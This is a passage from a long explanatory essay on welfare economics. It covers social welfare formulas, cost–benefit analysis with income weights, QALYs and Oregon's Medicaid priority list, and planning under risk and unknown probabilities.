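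Another way to relax independence is to let the ranking depend on a single benchmark. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, apply this to electricity grids that can't carry all the available solar power, so the operator has to reduce some owners' output. If the operator doesn't know how much a lost unit of output matters to each owner, they suggest ranking outcomes by the product of the owners' improvements over a complete shutdown. The idea comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining.

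If the council uses 0 for everybody as its benchmark, the products are 144 for P, 224 for Q and 216 for R, so Q wins. Multiplying the poor's row by ten makes all three products ten times larger, so the order stays the same. But the council has to justify the benchmark. Suppose it chooses a town with no public services, where the well-off would be at 5.5 and everybody else at 0. The products are then 78 for P, 70 for Q and 18 for R, so P wins, and the ability of the well-off to look after themselves counts in their favour.

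Finally, people can grade the options as good, acceptable or poor, and the option with the highest middle grade wins. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem doesn't cover this method. But it requires people to mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards differ too much, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a problem closely related to Arrow's arises.

### The objection that remains

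The sum, maximin and prioritarian formulas are all acceptable ways to combine sound, comparable figures for people's good into one ranking. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't support critics of maximising the general good who claim that no such formula exists. The council has to choose among these formulas on moral grounds. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that using richer information, such as comparable figures, is the most promising way to escape Arrow's result.

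The objection is stronger when people disagree about the comparisons themselves. Suppose the councillors all want to maximise total well-being and accept the figures in the table, but disagree about how much a point for the well-off is worth relative to a point for anyone else. Ann says 1, Bob says 0.9 and Carol says 0.4. As before, P has the highest total if the value is above 0.75, and Q does if it is between 0.5 and 0.75. Their answers average 0.77, which favours P. But they could just as well have said how much a point for anyone else is worth relative to a point for the well-off. Their answers would then be 1, 1.11 and 2.5, which average 1.54. That makes a point for the well-off worth 0.65, which favours Q.

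In *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1996), Roberts asked how to merge conflicting comparisons into one set. He found that if the comparisons cover only levels and gains, any method meeting some mild conditions must follow one person's comparisons and ignore everyone else's. If the councillors also agree on a fixed zero, they can raise each of their figures to a power and multiply the results. With equal powers, this values a point for the well-off at 0.71, whichever way round they express it, and Q wins.

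The same difficulty affects Harsanyi's method of imagining ourselves in other people's lives, because two people who use it can reach different answers. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) show that combining these answers leads to a problem like Arrow's, and recommend giving up the independence condition to avoid it.

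## What cost–benefit analysis and health budgets show

Governments have to route roads and pay for medicines even though people don't agree on how to compare one person's gain with another's. Economists have given them working formulas for these decisions. In cost–benefit analysis, an economist puts a money value on every effect a project would have on people, and the project passes if the gains exceed the losses. Health services with a fixed budget more often measure gains in years of healthy life than in money.

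### Compensation that nobody has to pay

In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor tried to answer Robbins using the example of Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and reduced landlords' rents. On Robbins's view, an economist couldn't say that the country had gained without comparing the landlords' loss with everybody else's gain. Kaldor thought the comparison was unnecessary. If the winners could have compensated the landlords in full and still come out ahead, the repeal had made the country richer. He considered whether the winners should actually pay to be a political question. John Hicks took up this way of judging policies in the same year, and economists now call it the Kaldor–Hicks test.

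The town's footbridge costs 90 and passes Kaldor's test because the three groups together value it at 100. It passes even if the council charges each group 30, which leaves the poor 10 worse off. The test requires only that the council could have divided the cost in a way that satisfied everyone, as Buchanan wanted it to do.

Amartya Sen's objection to this is hard to answer. If the winners do compensate the losers, the change is a Pareto improvement, so the new test is unnecessary. If they don't, the poor are still 10 worse off, and they have little reason to care that the winners could have paid them.

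In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that the test can also give contradictory results. Suppose Ann has two loaves and Bob has one cheese. A new trade policy would leave Ann with one loaf and Bob with two cheeses. Both prefer one of each to two of the same thing.

Bob gains from the policy and could give Ann one of his two cheeses. She would then have a loaf and a cheese, which she prefers to her original two loaves, and he would still have the one cheese he started with. If he kept a thin slice of the second cheese, both could be better off than before, so the policy passes the test.

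Now suppose the policy is in force and somebody proposes to repeal it. Ann would go back to two loaves and Bob to one cheese. This time Ann gains, and she could give Bob one of her loaves, less a thin slice. She would then have slightly more than the one loaf she has under the policy, and Bob would have a cheese and almost a whole loaf, which he prefers to two cheeses. Both would be better off, so repeal passes the test too.

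Both changes pass because the value of a loaf or a cheese depends on who has what. Scitovsky suggested approving a change only if undoing it would fail the test. That leaves the case of Ann and Bob undecided, and in 1955 Terence Gorman showed that with more than two options, even the stricter test can approve a series of changes that leads back to the starting point. An analyst assessing one footbridge can usually ignore these problems, because a footbridge hardly changes what other goods are worth to people. But differences in wealth affect the assessment of even the smallest project.

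### What the rich will pay

Cost–benefit analysts measure gains and losses by what people would pay to get or avoid them. Suppose a bypass must run past one of two districts with 100 households each. Households in the rich district would each pay £600 a year to avoid the noise, and households in the poor district would each pay £200. The analyst therefore counts the noise as a cost of £60,000 a year in the rich district and £20,000 in the poor one, and recommends the poor district. The noise may disturb both districts equally, but households in the poor district have less money to pay to avoid it.

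Analysts value safety in a similar way. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. It is a price for small risks, so it does not imply that anyone would agree to die for $10 million. American agencies use figures of about this size, based largely on the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs.

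Richer people will pay more for safety, so the method values their lives more highly if economists apply it to each group separately. In the mid-1990s, economists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued a life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in the poorest, and poorer countries protested. Within the United States, agencies generally use one figure for everybody, which looks fairer but can mislead. If a safety rule costs a poor family $100 and the family would have paid only $30 for the extra safety, an analyst who uses the national average may conclude that the family benefits when it would rather have kept the money.

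One defence of these sums is that nobody should read them as moral judgements. In Overcoming Bias' *Efficient Isn't Moral*, the economist Robin Hanson calls it a serious confusion to think that efficiency should be morality. He sees efficiency as a tool for finding deals that tend to get everyone more of what they want, so he would count the wants of anyone who could take part in a deal, including racists, animals and people who may never be born. He expects that racists won't get much of what they want if they offend others enough, because those people's wants count too. He accepts that the deals won't be moral if many of the people involved don't want to be moral.

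Hanson's position is consistent, but it leaves the council to judge where the road should go. If the council learns that the cheaper route for the bypass runs past the poor district, it has learned only what people would pay. The bypass isn't a deal either, because nobody pays the poor district. Hicks hoped that if governments followed the test for long enough, most people would win back on some decisions what they lost on others. That is plausible when the losers change from one decision to the next. But the poor district will tend to lose whenever it competes with a richer one, so its losses will add up.

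### Weighting the money

Economists can correct for this by giving each person's money a weight:

weight = (reference income / own income)^ε

The reference income is usually the national median, and ε measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. If ε is 1.4, a gain to someone on half the reference income counts about 2.6 times as much as the same gain to someone on the reference income.

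| Income | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.3 | ε = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the reference | 2.00 | 2.46 | 2.64 |
| The reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twice the reference | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

If poor households have half the reference income and rich households have twice that income, then with ε at 1.4, the £200 that a poor household would pay for quiet counts as £528, and the £600 that a rich household would pay counts as £227. With these weights, the road should run past the rich district.

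The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, defended such weights as correcting a clear empirical flaw, since ordinary cost–benefit analysis ignores the fact that an extra dollar is worth less to someone with a higher income. Critics reply that the weights can justify very wasteful projects. With an elasticity of 1.4, a pound for someone on half the reference income counts almost seven times as much as a pound for someone on twice the reference income. A project that takes £6 from the richer person to give the poorer one £1 would pass, although the government could move the money with much less waste through taxes and benefits. This is a good objection if the government will in fact make that transfer. If it won't, the critics are relying on hypothetical compensation, as Kaldor did.

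In *Advice on Guidance*, Blomquist takes a position between the two. He would show decision-makers each group's net benefits separately, but base the main estimate on conventional market values.

### What British and American guidance requires

The 2026 edition of HM Treasury's Green Book gives British analysts the formula above, with the national median as the reference and ε set at 1.3. Analysts who use the weights must show the unweighted results beside them. The Treasury describes 1.3 as an estimate, drawn from international evidence, of how fast the value of extra income falls as income rises, so it is meant as a fact about money rather than a prioritarian weight.

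The figure for how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer is not very certain. Discounting future benefits requires the same figure, because future generations will probably be richer, and HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* lists estimates from 1.0 to 1.5 and adopts 1.0. The British government's two figures, 1.0 and 1.3, give opposite answers if the rich households by the bypass would pay £900 instead of £600. At 1.0, a rich household's loss counts as £450 and a poor one's as £400, so the road runs past the poor. At 1.3, the losses count as about £366 and £492, so it runs past the rich.

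The US Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's staff, sets the rules in Circular A-4, and in November 2023 it rewrote the 2003 version. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, report that the new version recommended weights with ε at 1.4 but left agencies to decide when to analyse distribution. Agencies still had to publish unweighted estimates, but they could treat the weighted ones as primary unless these were less informative about a regulation's effects on welfare. The rules applied to new proposals from March 2024. In February 2025 the Trump administration rescinded them and brought back the 2003 circular, under which agencies describe distributional effects separately. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, replaced the 2023 version of the companion guidance on federal programmes with the 1992 version.

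The British Treasury also limits how analysts may use the totals. Analysts use them to make a first ranking of the options, but the Treasury considers this insufficient for a decision. They may not reject a project just because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below some threshold, and a project with a ratio below one may still be worth doing if it has large benefits that nobody can price. They should compare totals only between options that serve the same objective, so the council could use them to choose between two sites for a clinic, but not between clinics and a tax cut.

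### A common unit for health

A health service can't keep to that rule, because money it spends on hip replacements isn't available for cancer drugs. Many health economists therefore measure the benefits of every treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and being dead counts as 0. If a treatment lets a patient live ten years at 0.7 instead of four years at 0.5, she gains 7 − 2 = 5 QALYs. If it costs £60,000 more than the alternative, the cost per QALY gained is £12,000.

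To find the value of a state of health, researchers ask members of the public how many years of life they would give up for better health. If someone thinks that ten years with severe back pain is as good as seven years in full health, her answer gives that state a value of 0.7. People can also rate a state as worse than being dead, which gives it a negative value. The scale is supposed to be cardinal, meaning that equal differences in score represent equal differences in value.

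The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the English health service on which treatments to fund. For many years it generally accepted treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and in December 2025 the government agreed to raise the range to £25,000 to £35,000. There is a limit because the budget is fixed. A million pounds buys 50 QALYs at £20,000 each but only 20 at £50,000, so if the service funds the expensive treatment, other patients lose more health than its recipients gain.

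Unlike willingness to pay, this method gives a year of life the same weight whether the patient is rich or poor. But it gives less weight to years lived with a disability. An operation that adds ten years to the life of someone whose health has a value of 0.6 produces 6 QALYs, compared with 10 for someone in full health. Adding up QALYs also ignores how ill the patients were to begin with. Since 2022 NICE has multiplied the gains from treating the most severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7, which moves its method some way from the utilitarian sum towards prioritarianism.

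### The average patient or the lower quartile

Most QALY calculations use the average value that the public gives to each state of health. In *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, Manski and Mullahy (2026) ask what would happen if planners used a quantile instead. A planner who chooses the lower quartile ranks everybody by well-being and judges a policy by the person a quarter of the way up from the bottom. This is the rule in social choice theory of looking at one chosen rank, and the lower the rank, the more the planner cares about people who do badly.

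They applied the idea to a British survey in which 1,200 people each valued ten states of health. In one state, a person walks and washes without difficulty and has slight pain, but is extremely anxious or depressed and has severe problems with everyday activities. In another, the person has moderate trouble walking, severe trouble washing and dressing, and severe pain, but is only slightly anxious.

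| State of health | Average value | Lower quartile | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme anxiety or depression | 0.368 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Severe pain and trouble with self-care | 0.311 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

On average, people preferred the state with extreme anxiety, but its lower quartile was below the other state's because more people gave it a very low value. Two other states had the same average value, 0.228. One had a higher median, but at least a quarter of respondents thought it no better than being dead.

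Fewer than 90 people valued each of the two states in the table, so chance could explain some of the difference, but the example still shows what an average leaves out. Manski and Mullahy also point out that the survey doesn't let people record values below −1. To account for those missing values, analysts usually assume that values follow a bell curve, and the resulting average is sensitive to that assumption. Estimating a quantile doesn't require the assumption unless the quantile itself is below −1.

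Quantiles can miss benefits that the average reflects. Suppose a drug cures 40 per cent of patients, raising them from 0.5 to 1, and does nothing for the rest. The average rises by 0.2, but the median and the lower quartile stay at 0.5, so a planner who looked only at those would see no benefit. Manski and Mullahy object to treating the average as the only reasonable choice, but they don't claim that any one quantile is right.

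### Oregon's list

Oregon tried to use a formula of this kind to set priorities for a whole health programme. In 1987 the state stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for poor Americans. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died while his family was raising money for a bone-marrow transplant. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who was president of the state senate, argued that Oregon already rationed care by leaving many poor people without insurance. He wanted to insure everybody below the poverty line and limit the treatments covered instead. A commission would rank the treatments, and the legislature would pay for as many as it could afford, starting from the top.

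The commission listed about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments. For each one it estimated the cost, the improvement in quality of life and how long the improvement would last, using a telephone survey of about a thousand Oregonians to value the improvements. It then ranked the pairs by

cost / (improvement × years).

In its first list, released in May 1990, the commission ranked capping a tooth just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb that can kill the mother. It ranked splints for a painful jaw just above removing an inflamed appendix, and treatments for thumb-sucking above treatments for AIDS. The physician David Hadorn published some of the figures in 1991.

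| Treatment | Improvement | Years | Cost | QALYs per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | 0.08 | 4 | $38 | 0.32 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | 34 |
| Splints for a painful jaw | 0.16 | 5 | $99 | 0.8 |
| Removing an appendix | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | 47 |

All four treatments cost roughly $120 per QALY, so the formula ranks them close together. The money spent on one operation for ectopic pregnancy would pay for capping about 105 teeth. By these figures, capping those teeth does about as much good as saving the woman's life, which most people found absurd.

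Some of the commission's data were poor, but better data would not necessarily have removed the problem. A critic of the result might say that 0.08 is too high for a bad tooth. It implies that a patient would give up almost four months of life to avoid four years with the tooth uncapped, and few people who answer a telephone survey have thought about it that way. Or the critic might accept the 0.08 and deny that small benefits to 105 people can add up to one person's life. The first objection is about measurement and the second about ethics, and the commission could have learned a lot by finding out which one its critics meant.

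Instead the commissioners dropped the formula. They sorted treatments into 17 categories, with those that prevent death and restore full health first and maternity care second, and ranked treatments within each category mainly by how much good they did. They then moved individual items by hand when a position looked wrong. The 1991 list had 709 items, and the legislature funded the first 587. In 1992 the federal government refused to approve the plan, partly because the measure of quality of life might discriminate against disabled people. It approved a revised plan in 1993, and more than 100,000 people gained insurance after the plan began in 1994.

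The public result was therefore a success in some ways, but the numbers contributed little to it. In 1996 Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared the list with published studies of cost-effectiveness and found no clear relationship between them. The commissioners could see that tooth caps were in the wrong place because they already had firm views on tooth caps and dying mothers. They can't have had such views on hundreds of obscure pairs in the middle of the list, where a calculation would have helped most. If they had traced each absurd ranking to the estimate or assumption that caused it, they could also have corrected the wrong rankings that nobody noticed.

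### Leaving out the benefits

Since 2025 the American government has moved towards decisions with less calculation, the opposite of Oregon's first attempt. President Reagan first combined cost–benefit analysis with White House review of regulations in 1981, and later presidents mostly kept the requirement. In The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), Stuart Shapiro, who used to review regulations for the White House, says that when the analysis conflicted with what a president wanted, the president almost always won. But until recently presidents tried to respect the norm that analysis leads to better regulations.

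In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and to make sure that the savings exceeded the new rule's costs. According to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, this effectively means that agencies compare a rule's costs with cost savings instead of with its benefits. A White House memo in October 2025 listed benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom". According to *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher 2026), the Environmental Protection Agency decided in January 2026 to stop calculating the money value of better health when it sets limits on air pollution. It will count only the costs to industry, so a prevented death will add nothing to the calculation, whatever value the government puts on a statistical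 life elsewhere.

Some benefits are hard to price, and the British Treasury tells officials to consider them alongside the totals. But an official who leaves out a benefit that her agency already knows how to estimate makes her decision harder to check. When the Environmental Protection Agency argued for scrapping limits on vehicle emissions, it projected a net benefit. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) describes an analysis that corrected the agency's assumptions and accounting errors and found a net loss of $670 billion. Outsiders could redo the calculation because the agency had put numbers on both the costs and the benefits.

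## Choosing for many people under risk and unknown probabilities

The figures in a cost–benefit analysis are forecasts, like those in the council's table. For example, the poor won't reach 4 under policy Q if the new clinics can't find doctors. Yet Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that the classic results of welfare economics leave out uncertainty. Arrow's theorem, for instance, applies most naturally to people who know exactly what each option would bring.

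A roulette player faces risk because she can work out the chances. People who bet on horses have to form their own opinions about the chances, and those opinions differ. Economists usually call this uncertainty. With a new disease, people may have no good reason to settle on any particular probability. Economists reserve the term ambiguity for cases like this, where no single probability represents what a person believes.

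### Judging prospects or outcomes

A planner who knows the probabilities can judge a risky policy in two ways. Judging ex ante, she works out what each person can expect from it and then combines these expectations into one figure. Judging ex post, she combines what people end up with in each possible outcome and then averages across the outcomes. A utilitarian gets the same answer both ways, because the sum of the averages equals the average of the sums, but anyone who cares about inequality may not.

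In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), the economist Peter Diamond used an example to criticise Harsanyi's theorem. A government has one indivisible good and two people, Ann and Bob, with equal claims to it. Whoever gets the good has a utility of 4, and the other has 0. The government can give the good to Ann or toss a coin for it. The table also includes an equal split, which would be possible only if the good were divisible.

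| | Ann gets it | Coin toss | 2 each for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Square roots, judged ex ante | 2 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Square roots, judged ex post | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |

A utilitarian is indifferent between giving the good to Ann, tossing a coin for it, and splitting it equally between her and Bob. A prioritarian who judges ex ante finds the toss as good as the split, because Ann and Bob can each expect 2 from it. A prioritarian who judges ex post finds the toss no better than giving the good to Ann, because either way one of them ends up with nothing. Whitmeyer (2026) also compares a toss with an equal split in *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy*, and proves that under some consistency conditions a planner's choices between certain outcomes reveal only her average weights for different groups. Two planners who agree about every certain outcome can therefore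 still disagree about the toss.

Wienand and colleagues take the ex ante view, because they compare the prospects of children from rich and poor families as well as the incomes people end up with.

### Harsanyi's reply to Diamond

Diamond thought the toss was fairer than picking Ann, because it gives Bob a chance. Harsanyi's premises rule out this preference. If giving the good to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, the independence axiom implies that any lottery between the two is equally good. Diamond accepted the axiom for individuals but not for society.

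In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) describe Harsanyi's 1975 reply. He saw no reason why an official's lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature", which already distributes health and talent by accident of birth. If artificial lotteries made a society fairer, a government able to reshuffle everyone's genes at random ought to do so, but hardly anyone thinks that would be a moral improvement. Harsanyi advised people who wanted more equality than the sum of utilities allows to keep the axioms of rational choice and drop the requirement that society follow unanimous preferences.

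Other critics asked why the government should stop at one toss. Once Ann has won, it can again either give her the good or toss a coin. By the same reasoning, the government should apparently toss again after every toss, and nobody would ever get the good.

Epstein and Segal answer that Bob has had his chance by then, so his claim is no longer equal to Ann's. In their example, a planner has one indivisible unit of medical care and two units of money to give out. Care adds 10 to a person's utility, one unit of money adds 2, and two units add 3. The planner wants to maximize the product of the two people's expected utilities. Her best plan is to toss a coin for the care and give each person one unit of money, so that each has an expected utility of 7 and the product is 49.

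Suppose Ann wins the care. If the planner now starts afresh, she will give both units of money to Bob, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. But if she had planned this from the beginning, each person could have expected only 6.5, and the product would have been 42.25. Epstein and Segal therefore change the weights after the toss to reflect the chance Bob has already had, so that the planner consistently follows her original plan. This leaves Bob at 2 when he could have had 3, while Ann is at 12. Someone who cares mostly about how badly off people end up might prefer the planner who starts afresh.

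They also answer the point about genes by arguing that nature has already tossed the coin, and that another toss could add nothing or even make things worse. But their theory doesn't determine when a government should start counting people's chances, and a man born into a poor family could reasonably deny that his birth gave him a fair chance.

Lotteries also help prevent bias, an advantage that Harsanyi could have accepted. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said that the crew should have drawn lots, partly to guard against "partiality and oppression". A utilitarian can agree, because letting sailors or officials pick the victims is likely to have bad effects.

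### Fleurbaey's alternative

*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2010) argues that both ways of being averse to inequality have serious faults. Fleurbaey illustrates the problem with the ex ante approach using a change in climate that will help either the tropics or the higher latitudes and harm the other. Suppose both regions are now at 5, and the change will put one at 9 and the other at 1, with an equal chance of either region gaining. Each region's expected level is still 5, so a planner who judges ex ante thinks the change harmless. But she also thinks 9 and 1 is worse than 5 and 5, so she knows she will regret the change whichever region gains.

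The ex post approach goes wrong when everybody shares the same fate. Suppose a whole town can have 4 each for certain or take a gamble that leaves everyone at 8 or everyone at 1, with equal chances. The gamble gives each resident 4.5 on average, and Fleurbaey assumes that this average correctly measures a person's interest in a risky prospect. Yet the average square root is 1.91 with the gamble and 2 without it, so the planner rejects the gamble out of concern for inequality, even though it is in every resident's interest and can't create any inequality.

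Fleurbaey's solution uses the equal distribution that is as good as an unequal one, the device that Atkinson used to measure the cost of inequality. For each possible outcome s, the planner finds the level eₛ at which everybody could stand equally without making the outcome better or worse. She then averages these levels, using the probabilities πₛ:

V = π₁e₁ + π₂e₂ + … + πₘeₘ.

If the planner averages with square roots, 9 and 1 are as good as 4 each, so she rejects the change in climate, which would lower this average from 5 to 4. In the town that shares one fate, she accepts the gamble because it scores 4.5 and the certain option scores 4. Fleurbaey proves that she has to use some average of this kind if she accepts three conditions. She must never prefer an option that she is certain will turn out worse, she must follow people's expected utilities when everyone shares the same fate, and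 she must prefer one certain outcome to another if everybody is better off in it.

She will still find a coin toss between Ann and Bob no better than giving the good to Ann, because both are as good as each person having 1. Fleurbaey replies that if losing a fair toss is better for Bob than never having had a chance, the utility figures should include the difference. If the loser of a toss is at 0.5, even the utilitarian sum favours the toss, by 4.5 to 4. The philosopher John Broome had already defended this way of counting fairness.

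The approach also has a drawback, because the best choice may depend on the well-being of people whom the choice can't affect. Suppose Ann can have 4 for certain or take a gamble between 8 and 1, while Bob's level is fixed because he is dead. With square roots, the planner should let Ann gamble if Bob's level is 1, but not if it is 16. Prioritarians who add up square roots avoid this, since Bob's term is the same for both options. Like Adler's, Fleurbaey's planner can also overrule people who all prefer a gamble that will leave them unequal, such as the toss for 11 and 0.

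### When people agree for incompatible reasons

In the examples so far, everyone knows the chances. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler describe two men who both want to fight a duel because each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −5, and not fighting is worth 0. Each man then expects to gain at least 0.1, so the duel passes the Pareto test. But one will win and the other will lose, so their total falls by 4 whatever the true chances are.

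The men agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, says that Mongin coined the phrase "spurious unanimity" for such agreements, and gives the example of two sides that go to war because each is confident. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), Mongin objected to treating these agreements like ones in which people also have the same reasons.

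Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, suggest a test that separates the two cases. Unanimity counts only if a single set of beliefs, held by everyone, could justify each person's preference. The neighbours who swap bread for firewood pass because they differ in what they want, not in what they expect. The duellists fail because each needs a chance of winning above five-sixths, and no shared belief gives both of them that chance. Someone who shares Sugden's view of opportunity might object that the test also counts against a harmless bet between friends, who don't need a planner to tell them that one of them must be mistaken.

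Disagreement about the facts is a bigger problem for Harsanyi's theorem than this example suggests. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of a wet summer is 80 per cent and Bob thinks it is 20 per cent. The council considers giving Ann either 10 if the summer is wet or 8 for certain. She finds the two options equally good and Bob doesn't care which she gets, so society must rank them equally. If society maximises expected utility and gives Ann's utility any weight, it must put the chance of a wet summer at 80 per cent. But by the same reasoning, a similar offer to Bob would require society to put it at 20 per cent. It can't do both, so it must give one of them no weight.

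Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a result of this kind in 1979, and Mongin proved related ones in the 1990s. Under risk, a planner can both respect unanimous preferences and maximise the expected value of W. When people's beliefs differ, she must either defer to each person's beliefs, in which case her decisions won't fit any one probability, or use her own probability and sometimes overrule everybody, as she would to stop the duel.

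Mongin and Pivato find a similar weakness in Harsanyi's impartial observer, who doesn't know which member of society she will be. She gives each position an equal chance by following Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, which treats possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any. If she may form her own opinion of the chances, the argument's answer depends on that opinion. In the council's town, she picks P if she uses equal chances. If she thinks she has a one-half chance of being poor and a quarter chance of each of the other two places, she expects 5.5 under P, 5.75 under Q and 6 under R, so she picks R.

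### Can a planner respect everybody's beliefs?

People seldom have one exact probability in mind, but a planner may be able to use the probabilities on which their beliefs overlap. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) give each person a range of probabilities and count her as preferring one option to another only if it is better across her whole range. If Ann puts the chance of a wet summer between 30 and 60 per cent and Bob between 50 and 80, a planner can respect both by staying between 50 and 60. If Bob's range instead starts at 70 per cent, the ranges don't overlap and the planner has to ignore one of them.

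Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that overlap may not be enough. In this model, people regard some probabilities as more plausible than others. Ann compares two options at every probability, but she gives the first a head start at probabilities she finds implausible, so it can still win if it is slightly worse there. Nakamura proves that the planner's head start at each probability must be at least as large as the head start of each person who counts, adjusted for that person's weight. The planner must find some probability fully plausible, which means giving no head start there, so everyone who counts must find that same probability fully plausible. If the only probability Ann finds fully plausible is 54 per cent and the only one Bob does is 55, the planner has to ignore one of them, however similar their other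 views are.

The result assumes that for each person some choice matters to her alone, and that the planner must follow every unanimous preference, including one like the duellists'. A council might question both assumptions. Nakamura also notes that the rankings in the model can be inconsistent, which may describe how individuals choose but is harder to accept in a planner.

A further difficulty arises when some residents think policy A is better than policy B and the rest can't decide. Not everyone prefers A, but nobody thinks B is at least as good. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study a planner who must respect that agreement too, so she can't judge B at least as good as A either. They assume that the probabilities are known and that people are unsure only of their own tastes. Suppose everyone thinks a new park is worth somewhere between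 two and three new bus routes, but can't be more precise. The ordinary Pareto principle lets the planner decide that it is worth exactly three. If she must also avoid judgments that nobody makes, she must keep the whole range.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that, once the chances are uncertain, this sensible requirement conflicts with respect for everyone's tastes, even if they all have the same range of beliefs. It attributes the conflict to spurious unanimity again. In the duel, suppose both men agree that either man's chance of winning is somewhere between 10 and 90 per cent. Neither can say that staying at home is at least as good as fighting, since he would gain from the duel if his chance were 90 per cent. The planner then may not say it either, although she knows that the duel will leave them worse off by 4 in total. She can doubt that staying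 at home is at least as good only if she gives one man more than eleven times the weight of the other.

### Deciding without probabilities

Economists usually count a person's beliefs as rational if her choices are consistent. *Rationality of Belief* criticises this standard with the example of a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. He can act on that belief consistently. A council could likewise invent a probability and use it consistently, but that wouldn't give residents much reason to trust its decision.

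Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that planners often have to act before the science is settled and should not pretend that it is. Suppose a hospital observed 70 per cent of its patients without treating them, and half of these survived. Nobody knows how many of the other 30 per cent would have survived without treatment. If the hospital had treated nobody, survival could have been anywhere from 35 to 65 per cent. A larger study with the same share of unknown outcomes would not narrow this range.

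Researchers can narrow a range of possible probabilities by making more assumptions. Manski imagines three doctors whose records show that their patients' chance of survival is 40 to 70 per cent, 20 to 60 per cent and 50 to 100 per cent respectively. If all three doctors' patients had the same chance of survival, it would have to be between 50 and 60 per cent. But that conclusion is only as believable as the assumption, and Manski criticises researchers for often assuming whatever will give them a single number. He calls the result "incredible certitude".

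Manski makes the same complaint about climate science. Several dozen groups run their own climate models, and nobody has been able to show which one is best. Researchers commonly average the models' forecasts, partly because they believe governments want one number. He would rather treat each credible model as possibly true and look for a policy that does reasonably well whichever of them is right.

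Suppose a new treatment A yields 10 if one theory is true and 0 if the other is, while an old treatment B yields 4 either way. The planner's regret is the difference between the result of her choice and the best result she could have got if she had known which theory was true.

| | Theory 1 is true | Theory 2 is true | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
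| Everyone gets B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 60% get A, 40% get B | 7.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

A planner who maximises expected utility chooses A if she thinks theory 1 has a probability above 0.4. Under maximin she chooses B, since its worst result, 4, is better than A's. Under minimax regret she chooses A, because the most she could miss out on is 4 with A and 6 with B.

If she can divide the patients, minimax regret leads her to do so. When a share a of them get A, her regret is 6(1 − a) if theory 1 is true and 4a if theory 2 is true. The larger of these is smallest at a = 0.6, where both equal 2.4. Manski compares this to not putting all your eggs in one basket. Dividing the patients treats similar people differently, and some will do worse than others, but the hospital can draw lots so that each has the same chance of A. The hospital may also learn which treatment is better.

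### What each rule ignores

Expected utility works well if the planner has a probability she can defend. If she doesn't, she could follow Laplace and give each theory the same probability, but her choice would then depend on how she divides up the theories. With two theories, A beats B by 5 to 4 on average. If theory 2 is split into two versions, and A yields 0 under both, each of the three theories gets a probability of one-third. A's average then falls to 3.33 and B wins, although nobody has learned anything about the treatments.

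A planner can follow maximin without knowing any probabilities, but she then compares options only by their worst results. If A yielded 1,000 under theory 1 and 3.9 under theory 2, she would still choose B. In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* (1975), Harsanyi criticized John Rawls for using the rule to choose principles of justice. He thought it would force society to discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone already doing well.

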